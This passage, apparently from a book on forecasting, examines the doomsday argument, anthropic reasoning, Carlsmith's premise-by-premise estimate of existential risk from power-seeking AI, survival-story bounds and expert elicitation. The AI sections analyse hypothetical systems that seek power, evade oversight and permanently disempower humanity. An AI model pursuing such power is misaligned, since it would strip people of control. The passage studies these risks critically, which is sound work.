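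The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz replaces the two possible totals with a prior that treats every total from 1 to 10¹⁰⁰ as equally likely. With a birth rank of 100 billion, the self-sampling assumption then gives a total below 200 billion a probability of about 0.3%. This prior favours enormous populations so heavily that a long future remains likely even after a huge shift towards smaller totals. The 98% figure therefore comes partly from the choice of two convenient totals.

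A small total number of humans does not necessarily mean an early end. At the present rate of about 140 million births a year, it would take about 700 years for another 100 billion people to be born. If the birth rate fell far enough, humanity could last for millions of years without the total number of people ever born exceeding 200 billion. Bostrom adds that "doom" might mean only that people had evolved or redesigned themselves into beings who no longer count as human for the purposes of the argument.

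### Is existing evidence of a large population?

The commonest way to resist the argument is to count your own existence as evidence too. A future with 200 trillion people has a thousand times as many chances to include you as one with 200 billion. On the **self-indication assumption**, you should therefore weight each possibility by the number of observers in it before considering your birth rank. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, shows that the two effects cancel exactly:

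| Stage of the reasoning | Total of 200 billion | Total of 200 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evidence | 5% | 95% |
| After weighting by number of people | 0.005% | 99.995% |
| After taking the birth rank into account | 5% | 95% |

The dispute over the anthropic shadow was also about whether to count your own existence as evidence. Ken Olum illustrates the question with a thought experiment. An experimenter flips a coin and puts ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. If she drew her subjects at random from a huge pool, being chosen is evidence for tails, and your room number brings the probability of heads back to 50%. If she had decided to include you whatever the result, being chosen is not evidence either way, and your room number raises the probability of heads to 99%.

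Olum thinks existence is like the random draw. In the other version, you had to exist, and at most nine other people in the rooms could also have been certain to exist. A defender of the doomsday argument can reply that neither experiment is a good model, because there was no pool of possible people waiting to be created.

The self-indication assumption also has an awkward consequence. If physicists had two equally plausible theories of the universe, and one implied a trillion times as many observers, a "presumptuous philosopher" could tell them not to bother with an experiment because the assumption already makes that theory a trillion times more likely. Olum is willing to accept this, unless very large universes deserve a lower prior. *Is Many Likelier Than Few?* finds no compelling reason for the assumption and calls it ad hoc. Bostrom and Ćirković (2003) argue in *The Doomsday argument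 and the self-indication assumption* that one can consistently reject both the assumption and the doomsday argument.

*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* disagrees, and uses an example to show what rejecting that assumption implies. Suppose a device will destroy the world only if a random number between 1 and 50 comes up as 47, and nothing else is likely to end humanity soon. The chance of destruction is 2%, but doomsday reasoning with the two totals used above raises it to 95% before anyone has drawn the number. By similar reasoning, the first two humans could have been confident that they wouldn't conceive, because a child would have led to billions of descendants. A forecaster who would trust the 2% in this case has a reason to distrust the 98% in the other.

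### Gott's version and a yearly risk

The physicist Richard Gott published a version in 1993 that seems to need no prior. If you observe something at a random moment in its life, there is a 95% chance that the moment falls in the middle 95%. At the beginning of that stretch, 1/40 of the life has passed and the future is 39 times as long as the past. At the end of it, the future is 1/39 as long as the past. So with 95% confidence

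past / 39 < future < 39 × past.

Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. His rule gives the Wall another two and a half months to 312 years, and it fell 20 years later. If the human species is 200,000 years old, the rule gives it another 5,100 to 7.8 million years.

The rule also implies that something of age T has a chance of t/(T + t) of ending within the next time t, the same formula that Sevilla and Erdil derived from Laplace's rule. It gives humanity a 0.05% chance of ending in the next century. But if we treat you as a random human, we should measure history in births, because most people live in crowded periods. About 14 billion people will be born in the next century at current rates, and 14/(100 + 14) is 12%. Switching from years to births multiplies the risk by nearly 250, much as switching from length to volume changed the answer about the cubes. Unlike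 in the cube case, there is an argument for preferring births, but it depends on the self-sampling assumption.

Bostrom's main objection is that Gott ignored everything an observer might know besides a thing's age. For example, a man who has just loaded a truck with explosives to blow up Stonehenge should not infer from its age that it will last another century. Gott later supplied a prior that gives equal weight to every order of magnitude of a thing's lifetime. Olum replies that this is unreasonable for ordinary things. With Gott's suggested upper limit of 10^5,000,000 years, the prior would have given the Berlin Wall a one-in-a-million chance of lasting between one and 100,000 years.

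Gott's rule also doesn't account for long-lived things being more likely to be seen because they are around for longer. Once Olum corrects for this, an observer who learns a thing's age can rule out shorter lifetimes but learns nothing else about its lifetime. For example, a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying tomorrow however old it is.

Olum could check the rule against Broadway shows, since their runs end and leave records. For a show that has been open for four days, Gott's rule gives a 97.5% chance of closing within another 156 days. Among shows that opened between 1970 and 1990, 78% did. The rule does better for shows that have already run for a long time, but only because actual lifetimes in that range happen to roughly follow the distribution the rule requires, which Olum could learn only from the records.

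In *Apocalypse Now?*, Simpson (2016) uses the doomsday argument to conclude that the annual risk of global catastrophe "currently exceeds 0.2%" and that humanity has a 13% chance of not surviving the twenty-first century. (A 13% risk between 2016 and 2100 is about 0.17% a year.) He assumes a birth rank of 100 billion, a constant 140 million births a year, and a power law for the populations of civilisations across the universe. With a standard prior for the size of the smallest civilisation, the chance that humanity ends before another B births is B/(B + 100 billion), which is Gott's formula applied to births.

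Simpson claims that his result survives the self-indication assumption, which weights universes by their number of observers. Suppose one universe has a million civilisations of 200 billion people each, and another has a thousand civilisations of 200 trillion. The assumption favours neither, because both have the same number of observers. But a million people in the first universe share your birth rank of 100 billion, and only a thousand do in the second, so your rank favours small civilisations by a factor of 1,000. The example works because the universe with larger civilisations has fewer of them. If both universes have a thousand civilisations, they contain equal numbers of people with your rank, and the shift disappears. Simpson's 0.2% therefore depends on how the number of civilisations is related to their size, and astronomers have no data on that.

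### Who counts as an observer?

Choosing the set of observers raises the reference class problem in a new form. A doctor who chooses a class of patients can look up how many recovered, but the forecaster has to decide which observers she might have been, and she has no comparable record to consult.

Olum changes the coin experiment so that heads creates ten humans and tails creates the same ten humans and 990 chimpanzees. If chimpanzees count as observers, a human who finds herself in one of the first ten rooms should be 99% confident of heads. If they don't count, she should be 50% confident. She already knows that she isn't a chimpanzee, so it is odd that the answer depends on what chimpanzees can understand.

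Leslie replied that people may choose whichever class they are interested in, provided that they adjust their priors to match. For example, someone who wants to know about the future of two-armed humans can count only those. Bostrom's counterexample is the class of people who know that Francis Crick and James Watson discovered the structure of DNA. Suppose you are sure that this group will last exactly as long as humanity, and you give extinction before 2100 a prior of 25%. The question and the prior are then the same for both classes.

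The answers still differ. If the total number of humans will be 110 billion with extinction before 2100 and 1 trillion otherwise, the odds of early extinction rise about ninefold, which raises an initial probability of 25% to 75%. If the total number of people who know about Crick and Watson will be 5 billion with early extinction and 500 billion otherwise, the odds rise a hundredfold, which raises the same 25% to 97%.

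Simpson thinks that having several reference classes is not a problem as long as nobody chooses them after the fact. He illustrates this by ranking people by how far north they were born. The number of Scots born south of him is a fair guide to the number born north of him, and the same is true for Europeans or for everyone alive. The guide fails only if he defines the class by a landmark he chose because it is near his birthplace. Classes defined by knowledge of DNA or the invention of nuclear weapons have the same flaw, since people know which events happened shortly before their own time but not which will happen shortly after it.

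This rule is sensible and may exclude Bostrom's example, but it doesn't help us choose between *Homo sapiens*, all human species and all intelligent beings, because none of these is defined by a recent event. Bostrom holds that the reference class can't include rocks or leave out everyone born before you. He thinks the choice within those limits is partly subjective, like the choice of a prior.

Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, rejects the comparison between choosing a reference class and choosing a prior. A prior expresses a belief about the world, but the decision to include chimpanzees in the class doesn't, so it shouldn't affect anyone's estimate of when humanity will end. Neal also proves that the choice of class doesn't matter if one accepts both the self-sampling and the self-indication assumptions and the class includes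 everyone who could have made the same observations. The size of the class then cancels out of the calculation, and so does the doomsday shift. He prefers to use neither assumption and to ask only how probable each theory makes the existence of someone with exactly your memories, which usually gives the same answers as using both.

### Betting on doom

The doomsday argument produces a number, and its arithmetic is correct. The number of past births is roughly known, and the 5% is a judgement about ordinary dangers. But the factor of 1,000 comes from treating yourself as a random draw from all humans, including those not yet born, while giving no weight to the fact that you exist. Able people have argued about that premise for decades without agreeing even on what is wrong with it. In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom says he has met more than a hundred objections,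 many of them inconsistent with one another. Beard and colleagues found that arguments of this type had produced estimates as different as a less than 2.5% chance that humanity ends within 5,100 years and a 20% chance that it ends within a century.

Bets offered a way to test the premise for the cubicles, but here they give a frequency for all humans together, and someone alive today wants to know about people with her own birth rank. Suppose everyone who ever lives bets that the final number of humans will be at most 40 times their own birth rank. Whatever the final number is, 97.5% of them will win and the earliest 2.5% will lose, so calculating this frequency requires no prior.

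Suppose there are a hundred planets like ours. Five will have 200 billion people in total, and the other 95 will have 200 trillion. On each planet, the hundred-billionth person bets that her planet will have the smaller total. Only five of them win, so anyone who trusted the 98% figure would have accepted terrible odds. According to Olum, Leslie agreed that his argument doesn't apply when there are many such populations, and said that for a single universe we must stop judging probabilities by how repeated bets would turn out. On that view, the 98% figure holds only where repeated cases could never show it to be wrong.

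## Putting probabilities on the steps of an argument

The doomsday argument depends almost entirely on one disputed premise. People who argue that AI is dangerous usually rely on several premises that are more ordinary, such as the claims that companies will want to build very capable systems and that some of these systems will be hard to control. None of these premises is certain, so the argument can't prove its conclusion, but a forecaster can still estimate how likely the conclusion is by giving each premise a probability.

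She first writes the argument as a list of premises that together entail the conclusion. She gives a probability to premise A, then to B on the assumption that A is true, then to C on the assumption that A and B are both true, and multiplies:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

Since the premises entail the conclusion, the conclusion is at least as probable as the product.

### Carlsmith's six premises

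The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021). Joseph Carlsmith, who worked at the foundation Open Philanthropy, asked whether AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He considered systems with three properties: they outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion; they make and carry out plans; and they understand what they could gain from power over people. He calls these APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). Power is useful for almost any goal, so an APS system whose goals differ from what people intended may have a reason to seek it.

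| Premise | What must happen by 2070 | Probability if the rows above are true | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | People have strong reasons to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
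| High-impact failures | Some systems in use seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment | The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for disasters that don't fit all six premises. He called the numbers unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

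In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%, but the note he added doesn't give new figures for the premises. Raising each of the first five by about a seventh, to 74%, 91%, 46%, 74% and 46%, would bring the product to 10%. He might instead have changed his mind about only one or two. Without the separate figures, readers can't tell which part of the argument he now finds more convincing, although showing this is one of the method's main attractions.

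A reader who thinks that the timelines and incentives premises have already come true can update the calculation by setting both to 100%, which raises Carlsmith's 5.1% to 9.9% if nothing else changes. That reader should probably reconsider the other premises too. Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty took into account that fifty years is a long time to make progress, and researchers will have had less time if APS systems arrive early.

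### Where the reviewers disagreed

Twelve reviewers of the argument gave their own figures, and their overall probabilities ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same premises to a panel of superforecasters, selected for their accurate short-range forecasts. Carlsmith described the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* The table compares his figures with the panel's and with those of two reviewers at opposite extremes, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and the philosopher David Thorstad.

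| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Kokotajlo | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% | 77% | 75% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 75% | 0.1% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% | 90% | 30% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 95% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% | 98% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% | 44% | 0.00002% |
| Overall figure given | 5% | 1% | 65% | 0.00002% |

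Thorstad's figure is about one in 4.5 million, which is so small that the chance of a flaw in the reasoning behind it matters more than the figure itself. The same was true of Fouchier's influenza estimate.

The comparison between Carlsmith and the superforecasters is more informative. They nearly agree on the chance that AI systems will seek power and cause a trillion-dollar disaster, which is 14% on his figures and 10% on theirs. They disagree much more about whether such a disaster would grow until humanity had lost control for good. Carlsmith puts the chance of that at 40%, and the superforecasters put it at 5%. That premise accounts for a factor of eight in the 25-fold gap between the products of their probabilities.

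The catastrophe premise accounts for another factor of 2.4. Carlsmith regards it as largely a question of philosophy and ethics, which gives him less reason to defer to the panel, since a good record of forecasting elections doesn't establish who is right about such questions. For example, somebody who expects AI systems to create a good future could accept that humanity will lose power and still deny that this would be an existential catastrophe.

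The panel's overall figure of 1% is also five times the product of its figures for the premises. This needn't be a mistake, because the figures are medians, and multiplying medians doesn't generally give the median of the products. Suppose three forecasters answer two questions. One says 80% and 20%, another says 20% and 80%, and the third says 20% and 20%. The median answer to each question is 20%, and multiplying these gives 4%. But the forecasters' own products are 16%, 16% and 4%, with a median of 16%. The gap may also have arisen because some of the superforecasters didn't trust the multiplication. Good Judgment asked them whether it gave a different answer from a direct estimate.

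Asking forecasters several related questions can also expose tensions between their answers. The superforecasters gave APS systems an 80% chance of being possible and affordable by 2070, but put the chance of AGI by the same date at 40%. Carlsmith notes that these answers are technically compatible because the two terms are defined differently, but he wonders whether the definitions differ enough to explain so large a gap.

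### Four ways to survive

Three philosophers, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, work from the opposite direction. They ask how humanity might survive AI over the next few thousand years and describe four ways:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it that powerful.
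- **Alignment:** extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

If these four safeguards are the only ways to survive, AI destroys humanity only when all of them fail. "Destroys" here includes near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but not a world where AI systems govern but leave people a good deal of personal freedom. Cappelen and colleagues compare this to tossing up to four biased coins, where humanity survives as soon as one lands heads. They work out the result for five imaginary people. Each percentage is the chance that a safeguard succeeds if those to its left have failed.

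| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.88% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.61% |

These results are correct, but two other calculations in the article are not. A "hesitant pessimist" gives each safeguard a chance of between 5% and 25%, and the article puts the resulting risk between roughly 24% and 81%. The lower figure should be 0.75⁴, or about 32%. The error may come from using 30% instead of 25%, since 0.7⁴ is 24%. It appears in both the preprint and the published version. According to the article, the strong optimist's chance of survival is also 6,561 times the pessimist's, but that number is the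 ratio of the pessimist's chance of destruction to the optimist's. Their chances of survival are 99.99% for the optimist and 34.39% for the pessimist, which differ by a factor of about three.

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". If you think there is at most an 80% chance that one of the plateaus will save humanity, you accept at least a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI will exist. To keep the risk of destruction below 5%, you must then give alignment and oversight together at least a 75% chance of working, since 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05. They consider this a strong attitude for an optimist to need.

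It isn't very strong. Someone who gives alignment a 50% chance, and oversight a 50% chance if alignment fails, already has a 75% chance that one of them succeeds, and those are the moderate optimist's figures. The 80% for the plateaus is more doubtful. A shortage of training data might hold AI back for decades, but it is much harder to believe that it would for thousands of years. A ban would have to last just as long, in every country, even though each would gain by breaking it. These are good reasons to doubt the plateaus, but they don't determine whether the plateaus' combined chance should be 80%, 60% or 20%.

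The same difficulty came up with alignment. The article argues that AI systems will have goals that conflict with people's, and that they will seek power because it helps with almost any goal. Svarc replies in *Defending Alignment* that neither point justifies significantly lowering the probability of alignment. Nation states also favour some people over others and come into conflict, but this alone doesn't show that they will destroy humanity. And even if power is useful for most goals, an AI system may not want it enough to sacrifice everything else. For example, a father needs some power to look after his children, but more power isn't always in his interest.

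In their response, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that some conditions might make AI systems more hostile, such as people constantly replacing them and frustrating their goals. They add that the argument about power only has to shave "a few percentage points off the probability of alignment", but they don't explain how to calculate the number of points. A reader convinced by their argument could deduct two points or twenty, and one who agrees with Svarc could deduct none.

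### A floor and a ceiling

The philosopher Leonard Dung argues that the two methods err in opposite directions. Carlsmith's premises describe one kind of disaster and omit others, such as people deliberately using AI to destroy humanity. His product is therefore a lower bound, as Carlsmith says. The survival method can omit ways to survive, so its product is an upper bound. Dung's example is a world with many superhuman AI systems that have different goals. Nobody controls them, but none can take over because the others would stop it.

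P(all the premises are true) ≤ P(catastrophe) ≤ P(all the listed ways to survive fail)

Dung argues that adding "some other way to survive" to complete the list doesn't help, because nobody can estimate the chance of scenarios they haven't thought of. He recommends using both methods and checking them against each other. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, at least one of them must be wrong.

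Cappelen and colleagues accept in principle that their figure is an upper bound, and are happy to add Dung's scenario as a fifth way to survive. But they doubt they have missed much. They compare their method to estimating how likely a friend is to come to a party by listing the obvious reasons he might not, such as illness or a better party. He could stay away for some other reason, but that would be surprising.

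This reply doesn't fit well with "at least 5%", because an upper bound of 6.25% is compatible with a true risk of 0.1%. The moderate optimist's figure stays above 5% only if the unlisted ways to survive have less than a 20% chance of working when the four listed ones have failed. The comparison with a party is also imperfect, because a host knows from experience with many past guests why people stay away, and nobody has comparable experience with AI.

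Both bounds are guaranteed only if the probabilities used to calculate them are correct, and those probabilities are guesses. If the superforecasters are right that the disempowerment premise deserves 5% rather than 40%, Carlsmith's product falls from 5.1% to 0.6%, and his 5% is not a lower bound. The survival method's upper bound can also fail if the safeguards are weaker than the forecaster thinks.

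Carlsmith's 5.1% and the moderate optimist's 6.25% might seem to pin the risk down to a narrow range, provided that the loss of power Carlsmith describes would count as destruction for Cappelen and colleagues. The next table shows what happens if every input changes by ten percentage points. (Carlsmith's 95% can rise only to 100%.)

| Inputs | Carlsmith's floor | Moderate optimist's ceiling |
|---|---|---|
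| 10 points more hopeful | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| As published | 5.1% | 6.25% |
| 10 points more worried | 12.7% | 13.0% |

The range is narrow in every row, but the three ranges don't overlap. Dung's test can expose the inconsistency when a person fills in one list hopefully and the other anxiously, since a floor of 12.7% can't sit above a ceiling of 2.6%. The test doesn't detect a mistake made in both lists, so someone slightly too worried about everything will get a floor and a ceiling that are consistent but both too high.

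### The number of steps

Many people are reluctant to give any claim about the future a very high probability. Someone who never goes above 90% will get at most 53% from an argument with six premises. If she splits each premise in two, she will get at most 28%, although the argument is the same. Critics call this the **multiple-stage fallacy**. A reader commenting on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* pointed out that one could add dozens of premises like "and empty space hasn't collapsed yet". Ten of these at 99% each would cut the estimate by about a tenth.

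A commenter on another forum multiplied together six random numbers between 10% and 90%, and repeated this thousands of times. The average product is about 1.6%, so multiplying the probabilities of six uncertain premises tends to give a low result whatever the argument is about.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, another of Carlsmith's reviewers, used three steps. He gave 85% to timelines, 95% to alignment being hard and 95% to the rest, which multiply to 77%. Using fewer steps doesn't fully explain his higher estimate, since Kokotajlo used all six and still got 44%. Carlsmith also tried a three-premise version of his own argument and got 65% × 35% × 20%, or about 5% again. But he had tried to keep his numbers consistent between versions, so the matching result shows that his beliefs were coherent, not that they were accurate.

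Using fewer steps can hide how many things have to be true for a claim to hold, as Carlsmith replied in the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. For example, a builder asked whether a house will be finished by June may say 80% without thinking about the five suppliers who all have to deliver on time.

Lists of alternatives can mislead as well. Psychologists have found that people often give a possibility a higher total probability when its parts are listed, a pattern called the unpacking effect. Someone who thinks an AI disaster is 5% likely might hesitate to go below 2% for any of ten separate routes to it. At 2% each, the total risk is about 18% if the routes are independent. Similarly, the moderate optimist's risk halves with each added way to survive that is given a 50% chance, from 6.25% to 3.1% and then to 1.6%.

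This is a problem for Dung's hope that forecasters can make their estimates increasingly precise by considering more scenarios. Listing more disasters raises the lower bound on the probability of catastrophe, and listing more ways to survive lowers the upper bound. The bounds would move closer together even if the forecasters had learned nothing about AI and were only reluctant to write down very small numbers.

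### Steps that fail together

Carlsmith also warns that people may not fully imagine the earlier premises being true before they judge the next one. They then treat the steps as more independent than they are. To see how much this can matter, suppose that the world is either forgiving or harsh, with equal probability. In a forgiving world each of the four safeguards works 80% of the time, and in a harsh world each works 20% of the time. Taken separately, each has a 50% chance of working, so a forecaster who multiplies four 50% chances of failure gets 6.25%. The actual chance that all four fail is

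0.5 × 0.8⁴ + 0.5 × 0.2⁴ = 0.21,

or 21%. Each failure is evidence that the world is harsh, so the correct chances of failure are 50%, 68%, 76% and 79%. The nuclear engineer who forgot that two generators shared a fuel tank made the same mistake.

The survival method's upper bound is then less than a third of the true risk, even though the list of safeguards is complete. So Dung's upper bound requires both a complete list and forecasters who condition properly on each failure.

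Cappelen and colleagues correctly define each probability as the chance that a safeguard works if the earlier ones have failed. But the strong optimist, the moderate optimist and the pessimist each use a single number for all four safeguards, as if the failure of the first three were no evidence about the fourth. The preprint itself describes a connection between alignment and oversight, since AI systems in conflict with humanity would be harder both to align and to control.

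### Averaging other people's guesses

One person's guesses may be unreliable, which is a reason to combine many people's. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates surveyed 42 people interested in the subject, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. They gave probabilities for the steps in a version of Carlsmith's argument that assumes AGI will be built. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI. When Bates asked for that risk directly, the average answer was 23.2%.

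Bates then used a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had developed to explain why nobody has detected aliens. A computer picked one respondent's answer to each question at random, multiplied the answers and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%, and the geometric mean of all the products (calculated from the odds) was 1.6%. Bates concluded that the risk was almost an order of magnitude lower than most experts believed. If a single answer is 1%, the product can't be above 1%, because none of the other answers can be above 100%.

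This correctly explains why most of the products are small, but it doesn't make 1.6% the probability of catastrophe. The ordinary average of the same 5,000 products is 9.65%. In the forum discussion of *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, a commenter pointed out that the ordinary average is the right one if each product is the risk in one of 5,000 equally likely worlds. The same point applies to Freitas-Groff's reference classes. A few high products account for much of the average. About one in twenty was 50% or more, and these alone add at least 2.5 percentage points, more than Bates's entire 1.6%. They should count that much because, if those worlds are as likely as the others, they contain much of the danger.

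The commenter also showed that this figure didn't require the simulation. When a computer draws each answer independently, the average of the products approaches the product of the averages. Bates checked and got 9.74%, with the small difference probably due to missing answers. The earlier 18.7% was higher because Bates had averaged the answers to each question using the odds. The same survey can give 1.6%, 9.7% or 18.7%, depending on how the analyst averages.

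Mixing the answers at random also removes any connection between them. Suppose half the respondents answer 90% to each of two questions and the other half answer 10% to each:

| | Ordinary average | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's own product (81% or 1%) | 41% | 17% |
| Answers mixed at random | 25% | 13% |

In the real survey, multiplying each respondent's own probabilities also tended to give a higher result than multiplying probabilities drawn from different respondents, which suggests that people who were worried about one step were often worried about others. Bates acknowledges that the method is "incredibly brittle" when the steps are correlated.

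Bates replied to the critics that any single figure is misleading, and that the main finding is that we probably live in a low-risk world. But that doesn't follow from the survey either, because the spread of the products measures how much respondents disagree, not how much the danger varies between possible worlds. The commenter imagined two people who both put the risk at 50%. One thinks everything depends on something like a coin toss in 2040. The other thinks alignment is either very easy, with a 99% chance of survival, or very hard, with a 1% chance, and can't tell which. Only the second believes there are low-risk and high-risk worlds to distinguish, but both would write "50%" on the form, and Bates's method would treat them identically.

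### Where the inputs come from

The result is only as reliable as the probabilities multiplied, and the argument doesn't supply them. Carlsmith's 65% for timelines comes from forecasts and opinions that he doesn't discuss in his report. He gives reasons to think each of the next four premises fairly likely or fairly unlikely, but most of those reasons would fit a figure ten points higher or lower equally well. He admits that he hasn't thought very much about the 95%. Cappelen and colleagues made up their inputs to represent different attitudes, and Bates collected other people's guesses. No step in these calculations is based on data like the record of laboratory infections used in the model of an influenza pandemic.

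Writing out the steps constrains what a person can believe. Someone who accepts Carlsmith's first four figures but thinks the total risk is below 0.1% must give the disempowerment and catastrophe premises together less than a 1% chance. If she finds that hard to defend, she has to either raise her total or lower one of the earlier figures, but the method doesn't determine which.

Putting probabilities on the steps also shows which disagreements are worth investigating. Carlsmith and the superforecasters could argue for years about when powerful AI will arrive and hardly narrow the gap between their estimates, because the superforecasters already give that premise a higher probability than he does. They would do better to study how quickly people notice and contain failures in AI systems, and whether a system that had caused great damage could prevent people from stopping it.

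Carlsmith chose 2070 partly because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right. Some of his premises could come true without any catastrophe, and forecasters could then replace his guesses about them with observations. If AI systems cause a trillion-dollar disaster and people contain it, forecasters will also have one case that bears on the disempowerment premise. Until then, choosing between 40% and 5% for that premise is a matter of judgement, and the choice changes the final probability by a factor of eight.

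## Asking experts and testing their judgement

An analyst deciding whether to give one step of an argument a probability of 5% or 40% can ask experts. Regulators of nuclear power, food and public health often fill gaps in their data this way. The resulting estimate depends heavily on how the analyst asks the questions and combines the answers. In some fields, she can also test the experts' judgement.

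### From several opinions to one

**Structured elicitation** is a planned, documented procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) sets out the usual steps. The analyst defines exactly what she wants to know, writes the questions and tests them. She trains the experts to express uncertainty as probabilities, interviews them, gives them feedback and records everything so others can check it.

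An analyst who consults several experts usually needs a single answer, and one way to get it is to help the experts agree. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) describes how the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) does this. The experts declare any interests and share their evidence. Each then gives a lowest and highest plausible value, followed by a median and quartiles. Starting with the extremes discourages experts from settling on a best guess and giving too narrow a range around it. A facilitator shows the group everyone's answers, and they discuss the differences. If they still disagree, the facilitator asks what a rational, impartial observer who had heard the whole discussion would believe.

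Discussion among experts can reveal that one of them misread the question or missed an important study, but it can also allow a confident expert to persuade the others of something false. The alternative is to question the experts separately and combine their answers with a formula, which can give more weight to those who have done well on a test of their judgement.

### Cooke's method

In 1988, the mathematician Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed testing experts' judgement by asking them **seed questions** alongside the real ones. These are questions from the experts' own field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. In a study for the US Centers for Disease Control, for example, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200).

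For each question, the experts give three values, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. About one true answer in ten should then fall outside the range from the lowest value to the highest. If three out of ten answers fall outside an expert's ranges, she may just have been unlucky, since a perfectly calibrated expert would miss at least three 7% of the time. The chance of at least four misses is about 1%, and of at least five, 0.2%. Cooke's accuracy score is a probability of this kind, but it also takes into account whether the answers fall above or below the expert's middle values.

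An expert could get a good accuracy score by giving enormous ranges, so Cooke also scores how narrow the ranges are. He multiplies the two scores and gives no weight to anyone whose accuracy is below a cut-off. The analyst chooses the cut-off that makes the combined forecast score best on the seed questions. With three invented experts, the weights might be:

| Expert | Accuracy | Information | Product | Weight |
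|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 83% |
| B | 0.05 | 2 | 0.1 | 17% |
| C | 0.002 | 3 | 0.006 | 0 (below the cut-off) |

Accuracy affects the weights more than information does, because accuracy can vary between experts by factors of hundreds or thousands, while information typically varies by a factor of about three. The weights can therefore be very unequal. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, nine participants estimated how likely various elderly patients were to die within 30 days. Two surgical residents did so much better than the others on 14 seed questions that they received 93% of the weight. The group's estimates for different patients ranged from 20.7% to 62.7% with equal weights, and from 11.9% to 50.8% with Cooke's weights.

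### Does the weighting help?

Experts need testing. Colson and Cooke looked at 33 studies that used the method from 2006 to 2015 and found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate.

It is harder to show that Cooke's weights improve the combined forecast. In an early comparison, they beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the comparison used the method's own scoring formula and the same seed questions that had determined the weights, which gave Cooke's weights an advantage.

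Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, removed the second advantage by using about 80% of each study's seed questions to set the weights and the rest to score the result. For a study with ten seed questions, they repeated this for all 45 ways of choosing eight. Across 49 studies with 530 experts, Cooke's weights scored better in 42 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result this strong would happen by chance about once in five million times.

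The scoring formula was still Cooke's own, and the results were less one-sided than the count. On the questions held back, the equally weighted forecasts had a slightly better average accuracy score, 0.54 against 0.43. Cooke's weights scored better overall because they gave narrower ranges. For single best guesses, the plain average of the experts' medians missed the truth by 1.65 times as much as the median of a forecast combined with Cooke's weights, and by 1.46 times as much as the median of a forecast that combined everyone's full ranges equally. So most of the improvement in best guesses came from asking the experts how uncertain they were, which any analyst can do without seed questions.

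Scoring experts reliably also takes more questions than most panels have time for. Williams and colleagues cite a calculation that it takes 1,546 judgements to detect a difference of 0.1 in calibration between experts. They compared SHELF, Cooke's weights and equal weights on one clinical trial. All three methods did better than the individual experts, and SHELF did best, but one trial isn't enough to show which method is better in general.

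The answers to seed questions may also depend on one another. If a panel forecasts growth in ten neighbouring countries and an unexpected recession hits them all, a well-calibrated economist would miss ten times because of one surprise. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, estimated that in three studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. In his simulations, the usual score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts instead of the intended 5%.

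### Why nobody can set the test for extinction

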